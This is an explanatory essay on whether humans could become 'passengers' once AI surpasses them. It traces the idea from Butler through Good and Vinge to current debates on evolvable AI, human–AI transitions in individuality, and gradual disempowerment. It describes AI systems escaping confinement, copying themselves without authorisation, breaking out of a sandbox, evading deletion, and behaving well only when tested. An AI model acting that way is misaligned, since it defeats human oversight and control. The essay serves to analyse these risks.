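# Humans as passengers after superintelligence: whether people could keep agency once machines surpass them

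## What it would mean to be a passenger, and where the idea comes from

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that once machines think better than people do, humans may live on, perhaps healthy and rich, but as passengers, because machines will decide where civilisation goes. This forecast differs from the more familiar warning that AI might kill everyone, and it is older than the electronic computer. Most of it appears in a letter that Samuel Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863.

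### The terms

*Superintelligence* here means a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive field. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify, and neither does one that proves hard theorems but cannot run a business or negotiate a treaty. The *singularity* is the supposed point at which people can no longer predict or control machine-driven progress. The two ideas usually appear together, but a superintelligence that people could predict and reliably restrain would not amount to a singularity.

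*Agency* is the capacity to set aims and change outcomes according to them. Individuals can have it, and so can groups such as electorates and trade unions. The passenger claim is mainly about collective agency. Everyone could have plenty of personal agency, choosing their own friends, work and meals, while humanity as a whole had no say in what the world's mines, power stations and armies were used for.

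Much of the argument depends on the distinction between *formal authority* and *effective influence*. Formal authority is the legal or official right to decide, whether or not it changes what happens. Effective influence is the power to make outcomes different from what they would otherwise have been. A constitutional monarch who signs every bill that parliament passes has complete formal authority, because no bill becomes law without the signature. But the laws would be the same if someone else were on the throne or the signature were automatic, so the monarch has no effective influence over them. Conversely, an adviser whose recommendations a minister always accepts has a great deal of influence but no formal authority.

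Effective influence therefore depends on what would have happened otherwise, which makes it hard to observe. A monarch who has never refused a bill might still be able to refuse one, or might find on trying that the power had lapsed generations ago. Similarly, the members of a government that accepted every recommendation from its machines could sincerely believe they were in charge, but no one could tell from the record whether they were right until the government tried to refuse a recommendation.

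### Three tests for the passenger condition

In the *passenger condition*, people survive but have permanently lost effective influence over the direction of civilisation. That breaks down into three tests, and all of them have to be met:

- **Survival:** people are still alive.
- **Influence:** they cannot change the direction of events.
- **Recovery:** they cannot get that power back.

Several outcomes that public debate runs together look different once the tests are applied.

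| Outcome | Do people survive? | Can people change the direction of events? | Can they get that power back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| Successful takeover that spares people | Yes | No | Only if they can reverse it |
| Rule by a few people who command the machines | Yes | The few can | For everyone else, uncertain |
| Temporary delegation to machines | Yes | Not on the delegated matters | Yes |
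| Passenger condition | Yes | No | No |

A *takeover* is a seizure of power by AI systems against human resistance or without human knowledge. It is an event that could leave people in the passenger condition, but it could also fail or end in extinction. People could also become passengers without any seizure of power, through what the literature calls gradual disempowerment, in which machines replace people in many small steps, each perhaps sensible at the time.

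Rule by a few people who command the machines is the hardest case to classify. Humanity as a whole would not be a passenger, because some humans would still be steering, but nearly every individual might be. The difference matters for the excluded majority's prospects, even if it might feel academic to them, because human rulers quarrel, grow old and sometimes change their minds, and each of these has made political change possible again in the past. It is also unclear how stable the arrangement would be, since a ruler who approves everything the machines propose and understands little of it is in the same position as the constitutional monarch.

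In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent human disempowerment in a way that comes close to the three tests. They distinguish it from two other extreme outcomes, human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Under their definition, humanity permanently loses "meaningful influence over civilization's long-term trajectory" and any realistic means of restoring it. They add that this could happen to a large, healthy and prosperous population. Their broader category of lost agency overlaps with extinction, because extinction also ends human influence. The passenger condition corresponds to the part of that category in which people survive.

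Meaningful agency requires a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. People do not have to supervise every action or understand every component of the systems they rely on. Neither dependence alone nor a temporary loss of control therefore amounts to disempowerment. People already delegate to pilots and surgeons, for instance, while keeping the power to change the rules.

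A little notation helps Sienicki and Sienicki to keep two questions apart. They write *H* for the amount of effective human agency at a given time, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). They write *Q* for a conditional probability:

*Q* = P(agency is preserved or eventually restored | *F*)

where *F* is some specified hazardous process involving AI, such as the steady transfer of public decisions to automated systems. A low *H* describes the present: people have little influence now. A low *Q* describes an expectation: given what is under way, permanent loss is likely. Neither establishes that people have become passengers. *H* could be near zero during an emergency that everyone expects to end, and a process with a dismal *Q* might still turn out well. The scale for *H* has no calibration, as they acknowledge, and it leaves open how influence is spread among people, so two assessors could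 give the same society quite different scores.

A forecast of passengerhood needs the most evidence to meet the recovery test. Sienicki and Sienicki set out one possible sequence: consequential authority passes to AI systems, human agency erodes, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own argument. Evidence that officials defer to software supports the first step but gives very little support to the last. To show permanence, one would have to explain why later generations could not relearn the skills, rebuild the institutions or switch the systems off, and why no accident or conflict among the machines would ever give them the chance.

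One could also object to the influence test from the other side, by asking whether people ever had influence over the direction of events. The objection probably goes too far, because people have had real influence, though it has been patchy and slow. Campaigners and legislatures abolished legal slavery across most of the world, and governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. But nobody chose the Industrial Revolution, and much of history looks like drift. That should lower one's estimate of how much influence there is to lose.

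### From Butler to Joy

Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in *The Press* of Christchurch in June 1863, under the pseudonym Cellarius. It treats machinery as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people takes the place of the natural selection that acts on animals and plants. Butler argues that people are therefore breeding their own successors, and will end up being to the machine what "the horse and the dog" are to man. But he expects man to continue to exist, even to improve, and to be "probably better off" domesticated than wild.

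In the letter, Butler reasons that the machines will treat people kindly because they depend on people to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them. This reassurance holds only until machines can reproduce without help, and he concedes that they may one day do so. He then drops the reassurance and calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, remarking that if this is impossible, "the mischief is already done". However much of the letter is a joke, it describes a future that meets all three tests: people live on, the machines hold the real supremacy, and nobody can undo it. Nine years later, in *Erewhon* (1872), Butler gave the comfortable view to characters he plainly meant readers to doubt. In the novel's fictional treatise on machines, many people are content to become the machines' horses and dogs, which the treatise calls "so dishonourable a future".

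Alan Turing took up the idea from *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and that at some stage one would have to expect them "to take control", as they do in *Erewhon*. How seriously he meant this is open to dispute. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly study of Turing, notes that the remark follows some teasing of intellectuals who would fear for their jobs, and reads the irony as having a serious purpose. The remark is made in passing, and its only explanation of how machines would take control is that they keep improving and people do not.

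The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. His 1959 paper, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described people handing all the problems of science and technology over to machines, with utopia or extermination to follow depending on how the machines dealt with them. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), gives the standard form of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

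Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because the method of control would come from the machine that needs controlling, so people would have to trust the machine before they had the means to check it. They would hardly need the advice if the machine were already docile, and should hardly believe it otherwise. There are ways out of this circle (people might verify a proposal that they could not have invented), but Good does not give one in this sentence.

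The roboticist Hans Moravec did not think it would be a tragedy for humans to fall behind machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected machines to match human abilities within forty years, including the ability to perceive a complicated environment and act in it. After that, culture would no longer need human bodies. Machines would maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, human DNA would be "out of a job", and the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *After Life*, an essay on his website, "our descendents" design their still smarter offspring. The family language matters because, if the machines count as humanity's children, nobody has taken anything from humanity, and the passenger's complaint is only that of a parent whose children have surpassed them. Readers who don't accept the kinship will see only a description of machines replacing humans.

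Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its present meaning. The word was already in use. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of an approaching singularity in history, but von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) made superhuman intelligence the essence of the idea. He also thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence, which was that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

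Vinge considered the obvious defences and rejected each. Laws against building such machines would fail because every advance in automation brings so large a competitive advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. Confinement would fail because a mind running a million times faster than its jailers would have years of its own time to devise helpful advice that would also set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour. The first and third arguments depend on competition among people rather than on the machine's powers, so they are only as strong as the assumption that governments and firms cannot co-ordinate. Vinge did think people could influence the starting conditions, and he compared them to someone who sets off an avalanche.

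His comparison with animals is also weaker than it looks. He attributes people's dominance over chimpanzees to greater intelligence, but language, accumulated culture and large-scale co-operation surely account for much of it. An artificial mind would not automatically have equivalents of these. Sienicki and Sienicki argue similarly, about present-day risk, that a system may excel at mathematics, science or software and still have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. It would need permissions, resources and time to turn its ability into control.

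People might hand all of that over. The best-known statement of this possibility reached a wide public through Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems. The passage suggests that people may drift into such dependence on machines that they have "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions", without knowingly giving up power or having machines seize it. Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was quoting the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Some writers credit the drift argument to Joy, but his contribution was to take it seriously despite its source.

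The drift argument assumes less than Good's and Vinge's arguments, which require a machine that outthinks everybody. It requires only machines that people cannot do without, which is also how Butler's letter ends. Somebody who doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive can therefore answer Good and Vinge, but still needs a different answer to Butler and to the passage in Joy.

These texts rely on analogy rather than measurement, and their analogies point to quite different fates. Butler's horses and dogs are useful to their owners, who feed them, while Vinge's rabbits are of no use to anyone and have no say in where the road goes. The passenger is a milder image than either, and no first use of it has come to light. It can mislead, because passengers have normally chosen their destination and the driver works for them, but neither is part of the definition above. A contemporary version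 is *the park ranger scenario*, a short online notice for a longer essay. Its hero is 81, lives in a mountain cabin in 2078 among wolves that no human agency reintroduced, is "completely, structurally irrelevant", and feels fine about it. The forum LessWrong rejected the post under its rule against text written with heavy help from language models, so it is evidence only of how the idea circulates.

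### The forecasts in late 2026

Three of these writers dated their predictions. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and was wrong. Moravec expected human-level machines within forty years, by 2028. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. If it never came, he expected hardware progress to level off because nobody could automate the design work behind it, leaving machines that were very powerful but never set off an intellectual runaway. As of October 2026, neither 2028 nor 2030 has passed, and no publicly known system meets the definition of superintelligence given above. Sienicki and Sienicki cautioned that month that many proposed routes to catastrophe still depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise.

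## How evolution could pass from people to machines

Butler's 1863 claim that people were breeding their machines was mostly a figure of speech, since steam engines do not reproduce. But anyone can copy software exactly at almost no cost. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over whether AI systems could come under natural selection in the full sense. If they did, traits that helped a system spread would become more common, whether or not anybody wanted them. People could then lose control over how machines develop, even if no machine had planned it.

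### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection requires three conditions. *Variation* means the members of a population differ. *Heredity* means offspring resemble their parents in those differences. *Differential reproduction* means the differences affect how many offspring each member leaves. None of these conditions requires genes or cells, so a population of computer programs that meets all three will also evolve.

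Present AI systems vary. Developers keep releasing new models, and when they publish a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour), other people modify it by training it further on new examples, attaching adapters (small sets of extra weights) or merging it with another model. Agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, also differ in their instructions, tools and stored memories.

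Heredity is also strong among AI models. A copied model is identical to the original, and a modified one usually keeps most of what its parent could do. A model trained from scratch has no parent in this sense, although it may learn from text that older models wrote.

Differential reproduction is the condition AI systems least clearly meet. They meet it in a minimal sense, because popular models run in huge numbers of copies while unpopular ones disappear, and the models' own traits partly explain the difference. But wheat meets it in the same sense, and in both cases people do the copying and copy what they find useful. The 2022 essay *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* treats this as decisive. It recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, along with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans.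 The essay replies that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it.

Once the conditions hold, a small advantage is enough, and the time it needs depends heavily on the length of a generation. Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 110 copies for every 100 that the ordinary type leaves. The ratio of variant to ordinary type starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The variant reaches half the population after *n* generations, where

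(1/99) × 1.1^*n* = 1, so *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to half | If a generation takes a week | If a generation takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 11 weeks | 280 years |
| 10% | 48 | 11 months | 1,200 years |
| 1% | 462 | 9 years | 11,500 years |

A human generation lasts roughly 25 years. If a generation of programs lasts a week, a change that would have taken people from the early Middle Ages to the present could spread through a population of programs in under a year. If a generation lasts three months, which is closer to the pace at which developers replace their models, the variant with a 10% advantage would need twelve years to spread. A generation of instructions for agents could last only hours.

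The calculation also assumes that the advantage never changes and that every copy inherits it. If one copy in eleven lost the advantage, the variant's share would not grow, which is why exact copying matters so much. The arithmetic is the same whether the advantage comes from being more accurate, more charming or better at avoiding deletion.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gave an early version of the full argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. He expected this selection to give AI systems the drives typical of evolved animals, namely to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources.

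The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that this does not follow. Maarten Boudry put their case to a wider readership in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents begin to direct it. Dogs evolved, but people chose which ones bred, often favoring the docile ones. AI developers likewise choose with foresight, and even a ruthless market may reward obedience if customers want it. Boudry and Friederich do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's claim. If superintelligent systems went feral, reproducing without human supervision and competing in a truly Darwinian way, the danger to human societies could be grave.

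*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist. The term "evolvable AI" covers AI systems that copy themselves with inherited variation and so come under natural selection. It also covers systems whose learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve.

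Müller and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In the *breeder* regime, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. Computer scientists already do this routinely, and The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder improves a language model's instructions by repeatedly varying them and keeping what works. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, rediscovering central ideas of machine learning.

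In the *ecosystem* regime, nobody sets the standard for selection. Variants become more common simply because they spread, persist, take resources or evade restrictions. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in such settings reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

Their evidence comes from decades of experiments with digital organisms. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, self-replicating programs with no assigned goal competed for computer memory and processing time. Parasites soon appeared that skipped the resource-intensive work of copying themselves and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also emerged, and cheats invaded them. Avida, a later platform, kept each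 organism in its own protected memory and rewarded it for performing logical tasks. When experimenters let hosts and parasites evolve together in Avida, the conflict repeatedly drove the evolution of more complex functions.

These results are good evidence about what happens once programs replicate freely, but much weaker evidence that AI systems will start to do so, because Ray wrote the first Tierran organism to copy itself. The programs were also tiny and ran in a sealed environment where no one was trying to remove them.

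The worked example above covers only how an existing variant spreads. In biology, a useful variant often takes longer to appear than to spread, because mutations are random and useful ones are rare. Müller and colleagues expect AI to shorten this wait. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at the forge, but an AI system could write what it learned in use into the weights or instructions its copies receive. Biologists call this *Lamarckian inheritance*. Adapters and merges would let one lineage take over an improvement from another, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a further step, in which a language model predicts what function it needs in order to survive, then finds code that supplies it.

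Something similar already happens when developers train a new model. *Instrumental succession*, an August 2026 paper, points out that the words and phrasings people use most often take up the most space in the training text, so the model starts out with habits that people had to learn.

Directed improvement is faster than blind mutation, but it is also closer to engineering, and people control it as long as they direct it. It starts to threaten human influence when machines choose both the changes and the standard of success.

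The machines would not need to be very clever either. The rabies virus has no mind, yet it alters mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria unintentionally filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms. Müller and colleagues conclude that evolvable AI might become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. If so, doubting that superintelligence will arrive does not answer this argument, just as it did not answer the drift argument that Joy made famous.

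Attempts to control AI could make matters worse. Any imperfect method of deleting unwanted systems would favour those best at avoiding deletion, just as an antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans"; if it dominated people without replacing them, they would be passengers.

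According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper identifies two thresholds that AI has not crossed. Machines still depend on people for upkeep, and the rules under which developers deploy AI still limit open-ended evolution. Experiments with self-improving agents mostly take place in closed test environments under human oversight.

### The dispute over how near the danger is

Boudry accepts the distinction between regimes but disputes that AI is approaching the dangerous one. He sent PNAS a short commentary and makes the argument at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on his website.

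Much of the disagreement is about intermediate cases such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Some of the changes improve the agents' coding, which makes the system better at improving itself. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards the ecosystem regime. Boudry replies that reproduction depends mainly on how the agents perform on two sets of programming problems that people chose. An agent that fails at them has no offspring, and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

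Evolution could also pass to machines through the open market in AI models. Müller and colleagues argue that control has already dispersed, because hobbyists, customers, competitors and criminals all copy and modify published models for their own reasons. A company may select for docility while an online platform selects for whatever holds users' attention. Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers bred medieval crops in many directions at once, without a central programme. He argues that such varied selection makes it less likely that all AI lineages would converge on selfishness. On his view, a criminal who breeds an AI for fraud is still a breeder, and the harm comes from the criminal's intentions.

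Boudry is right that having many selectors is different from having none. But human selection can favour traits that no human wants. Farmers who weeded their wheat by eye removed the weeds that looked least like wheat, so the surviving weeds came to resemble it. Rye probably became a crop in this way. An AI developer who discards models that fail a safety test could similarly select for models that behave well only when tested.

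Müller and colleagues raise a related objection. They argue that farm animals are a misleading comparison because richer milk does not help a cow escape, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry's counterexample is the chess program, which far outplays every grandmaster but is no harder to control than it was decades ago. This example shows that skill does not automatically bring a wish to escape. It is less useful for understanding agents that write software and operate computers, because they are selected for the skills an escape would require.

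In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that as systems grow more complex, breeders will be able to judge them only by outward behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They say regulators should act on the worst outcome that expert opinion allows when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

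The copying experiments are the most important new evidence, because in April the paper had described known agents as incapable of full self-replication. The copying abilities did not evolve, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, but they make a transition to the ecosystem regime possible. A lineage would also need to find computing power repeatedly, survive attempts to remove it, and pass on differences that affected its success.

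Boudry continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?*. He accepts that breeders may soon have only outward behaviour to guide them, but points out that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He finds the appeal to precaution one-sided because delaying a useful technology also does harm, and cites opposition to nuclear power as an example. He also argues that a moth with deceptive markings leaves more offspring if the deception works, whereas nothing about a language model's future depends on whether it fools a user.

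That may be true of a single conversation, but it is less clearly true of a model's development, because developers retrain or discard the versions they catch misbehaving. Boudry counts this as domestication working properly, and it may well be, but it works only on deception that developers detect.

A commenter on Boudry's post thought events had already refuted him. The commenter cited an attack in the summer of 2026 in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that agents can act outside the limits their developers set, but it would be evidence of evolution only if variants had inherited differences and some had spread at the expense of others. The commenter didn't show that this happened.

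The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Boudry thinks it plausible that self-replicating AI will eventually get loose, by accident or malice, and he supports a ban on releasing it. He expects an arms race to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This offers some reassurance that people would survive, but very little that they would keep their influence. A host whose parasite kept it alive but altered its behaviour would be much like a passenger.

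If the dispute is about nearness, it would help to have a way of measuring it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators look for a working evolutionary loop in the whole system around a model. They list five properties to assess:

- whether the system can replicate or start new instances by itself;
- whether its instructions, memories, tools, code or adapters persist and pass to later versions;
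- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or retraining itself;
- whether anything selects among the variants, including rewards, popularity, profit or success at evading controls;
- whether it has access to an environment in which to spread, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

They would have developers keep records of descent for each important component, so an auditor could trace where a trait came from. They also want fixed conditions for release, such as barring any agent that can acquire cloud computing by itself, and they want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?"

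Rana and Singh's example is Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run. It has persistence and variation, but a single run leaves no offspring, so it would not have a complete loop. This suggests the list can distinguish systems that have a complete loop from those that don't. But they give no numerical thresholds, so an assessor could not say how much copying or inherited difference is too much.

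### Becoming part of something larger

Evolution among machines would leave people out of the process that mattered, but in the most literal version of the passenger scenario they would take part in it as components of a larger unit. Biologists know many precedents, called *transitions in individuality*, in which formerly independent beings became parts of a unit that reproduces as one. For instance, genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells joined into animals and plants.

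The textbook case is the complex cell, from which all animals, plants and fungi descend. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) explains that this cell most likely arose when a bacterium united with a host from another group of microbes, the archaea. The ancestors of both could live and reproduce alone. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies most of its usable energy.

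The bacterium lost nearly everything that had made it independent, including most of its genes. A human mitochondrion has only 37. The cell's nucleus now holds the genes for most of the proteins a mitochondrion needs, and a mitochondrion can reproduce only inside a cell. By numbers, the bacterium's lineage is one of the most successful in the history of life, since nearly all animals, plants and fungi carry mitochondria in their cells. Yet it meets all three tests for a passenger, so far as they can apply to a bacterium: it survived, it lost control over the direction of the whole, and it cannot get that control back. Its case also suggests how a loss could become permanent, because its descendants no longer have the equipment to live any other way.

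The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey first asked whether the same could happen to people in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg argued that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into an integrated unit that selection acts on as a whole. Rainey then worked out how a lineage might be absorbed into a unit with something it had made, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026).

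Species often produce things that affect their own evolution. Language profoundly changed human evolution, but it remained part of how people live and never became a separate population. Transmissible cancers are at the other extreme. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as one animal's cells and now spread from devil to devil as a lineage of their own. Rainey considers three ways AI could go further than language has.

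*Persistent AI* lasts, accumulates information and improves through retraining, as today's large language models do, but it does not reproduce. More and more of human life comes to depend on it. It could change the course of human evolution by affecting which people have children and how many they have. But a person and such a system have no joint offspring, so they do not form a new individual. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. People would then depend on that system for their evolutionary success, but only the people would reproduce.

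*Replicating AI* forms its own lineages, which enter partnerships with people as the bacterium did with its host. If each partner did better with the other, selection could bind them together. But if their interests diverged, the partnership would need some way to punish cheats or choose better partners. Rainey's replicating AI is evolvable AI that has settled into co-operation with people.

*Inherited AI* passes from parents to children as part of human development. Rainey's example is an institution that gives every child an AI system derived from those its parents used. A reliable rule of transmission is enough, so nobody has to alter human genes. Each pair of person and AI would then have parents and offspring, and if some pairs left more descendants than others, selection could shape the pair as a whole.

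On this account, replicating AI and inherited AI could each create a new individual, and Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for a transition that begins inside a lineage. Persistent AI could not, because the account holds that selection requires reproduction. However, *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, an October 2026 paper, uses simulations to argue that populations can undergo Darwinian evolution even if their members never reproduce. Persistent AI might therefore be able to evolve, but that would not make the AI and the people who use it a single individual.

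The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* states that human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation for selection to act on the combination. To find evidence of this with inherited AI, researchers would need to follow families over several generations and show that children's pairings with AI resembled their parents' pairings in ways that genes and ordinary upbringing did not explain, and that these resemblances affected the number of descendants. The best sign of a completed transition would be a trait that helped the pairing at the expense of the person. Parents do hand down devices, accounts and subscriptions, but Rainey classes that as cultural transmission, and it falls far short of this standard.

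The growth example suggests another reason for doubt, at least about the pace. A pairing that reproduces when people have children takes about 25 years per generation. Even with a 10% advantage, it would take about 1,200 years to grow from 1% of the population to half. A government could impose AI systems on every child much sooner, but that would be a political decision that a later government could reverse.

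The shift might happen faster through businesses. They compete and vary, but they do not ordinarily produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that this could change if a portable AI system held a company's routines and accumulated knowledge, and could start copies of the company elsewhere and recruit people to staff them. Selection would then favour companies that copied themselves reliably, and those companies would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. This is speculative, but it would not require any change in human reproduction.

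Rainey argues that the founders of a transition have no special claim to be in charge. The archaeal partner gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium ended up subordinate. Selection on the combination of people and AI would not favour people for having made the AI, and control would tend to go to whichever part was best placed to co-ordinate the rest. The precedent shows that coming first is no protection, but not that the machine would take control.

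### Doubts about a new individual

Even human society's status as a major transition is disputed. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, who introduced the idea of major transitions in 1995, argued that humans are the product of one. Their account combined changes in how life stores and transmits information with the appearance of new higher-level units of selection, and Rainey separates the two. Language clearly changed how information is transmitted, but a human society is a poor example of a new unit of selection because its members still have their own children, whereas most workers in an ant colony leave reproduction to the queen.

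Biologists have made the same complaint about the theory in general. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, critics found that the original list of eight transitions lacked theoretical unity, and researchers have since focused on how new populations of evolutionary individuals emerge. That stricter standard weakens the case for calling evolvable AI a major transition. Müller and colleagues point to rising complexity, new forms of heredity and teams of agents that begin to work as units. Only the teams bear directly on individuality, and agents in a team may still reproduce separately.

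A further transition is also not guaranteed. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) reports Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's own view that the known transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more.

A combined unit might not have a mind of its own either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one, meaning a single system that maintains and revises a shared picture of events. He ranks human–AI relations in five levels, from tool use to full cognitive integration, and finds the lower levels common and the highest "not established". A navigation system, for example, may become indispensable to a driver and still be only an external aid. If Shi is right, people could become parts of an evolving unit that no human or machine steers, and the image of a passenger with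 a driver would not fit.

Joanna Bryson, who works on AI and its governance, rejects biological metaphors for systems that people engineer. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she argues that the power to engineer brings a kind of responsibility that does not arise in true evolution. Her objection is especially strong against inherited AI, because people can refuse to set up the institutions needed to enforce the rule of transmission. A press release about Rainey and Hochberg's paper, from the German science news service idw, similarly concedes that whether humans and AI merge will depend less on the technology than on how governments and institutions shape the relationship. The objection is weaker against feral AI, because the engineers responsible for releasing it might be unable to recall it.

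### Whether machines would have a reason to keep people

The bacterium survived because it was useful to the cell, and the biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks people could be safe for a similar reason. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, he argues that a superintelligence would have little reason to fight people for the Earth. People need a thin, wet layer at the surface of one planet, while machines do best in a cold vacuum and could have the rest of space. Earth offers them little besides its people and the materials that people extract.

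People are also useful to machines, so a sensible machine would keep them. Stock imagines a mediocre AI plotting to make people its servants without their noticing. It would have them build power stations, manufacture chips, mine rare earths and put AI in charge of weapons. He observes that people are already doing all of this, at great expense and in competition with one another.

Some of this is a joke, but the reasoning is close to Butler's and has the same weakness, which is that people are safe only while machines need them. Stock also describes how a superintelligence could get rid of humanity if it wanted to, though he doesn't believe it would. It would wait a hundred years while people trained robots to do everything people do now, then switch itself off and leave the world helpless. By then, the robots would also have removed the practical reason for keeping people.

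Being useful might give people more than survival, since workers whom machines could not replace could refuse to work. But they would have to know they had this power and be able to act together. Stock's contented servants do not know they have it, because they believe the machines are serving them. Mitochondria have no such power, and even their survival is not completely secure. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, had mitochondria but lost them after acquiring bacterial genes that did the one job the cells still needed mitochondria for.

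## How people could lose influence without a takeover

Butler and Stock both thought people would be safe as long as machines needed them. People already have similar protection against their own institutions, because governments, employers and armies cannot function without them. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and five co-authors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this protection without any machine rebelling. A version of the argument, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year.

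The many small replacements that make up gradual disempowerment could all be legal, and most could be popular.

### The argument in six premises

Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Institutions such as governments, markets and the media currently serve people tolerably well.
2. They do so partly because they need people's work, consent and attention.
3. Machines will become able to supply most of what institutions need from people, more cheaply or to a higher standard.
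4. Competition will push institutions to replace people, and those that refuse will lose out to those that don't.
5. Institutions that no longer need people will serve them less well, and voting, buying and protesting will not make up the difference.
6. As each institution drifts, people will find it harder to correct the others, until they can no longer recover their influence.

The conclusion is the passenger condition or something worse, since Kulveit and colleagues think people might eventually struggle even to feed themselves.

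Most of the argument's novelty is in the second premise. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or boycott a product, but they also do so without trying, because institutions depend on human labour and judgement. It is hard to tell how much this unintentional influence matters, because no society has ever been without it.

Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from taxes on what citizens earn. If half the citizens stop work in protest, the government loses 40. If automated businesses later supply 90 of the 100 units and citizens only 10, the same protest costs the government 5. The citizens have the same rights as before and are just as angry, but the government has much less reason to negotiate.

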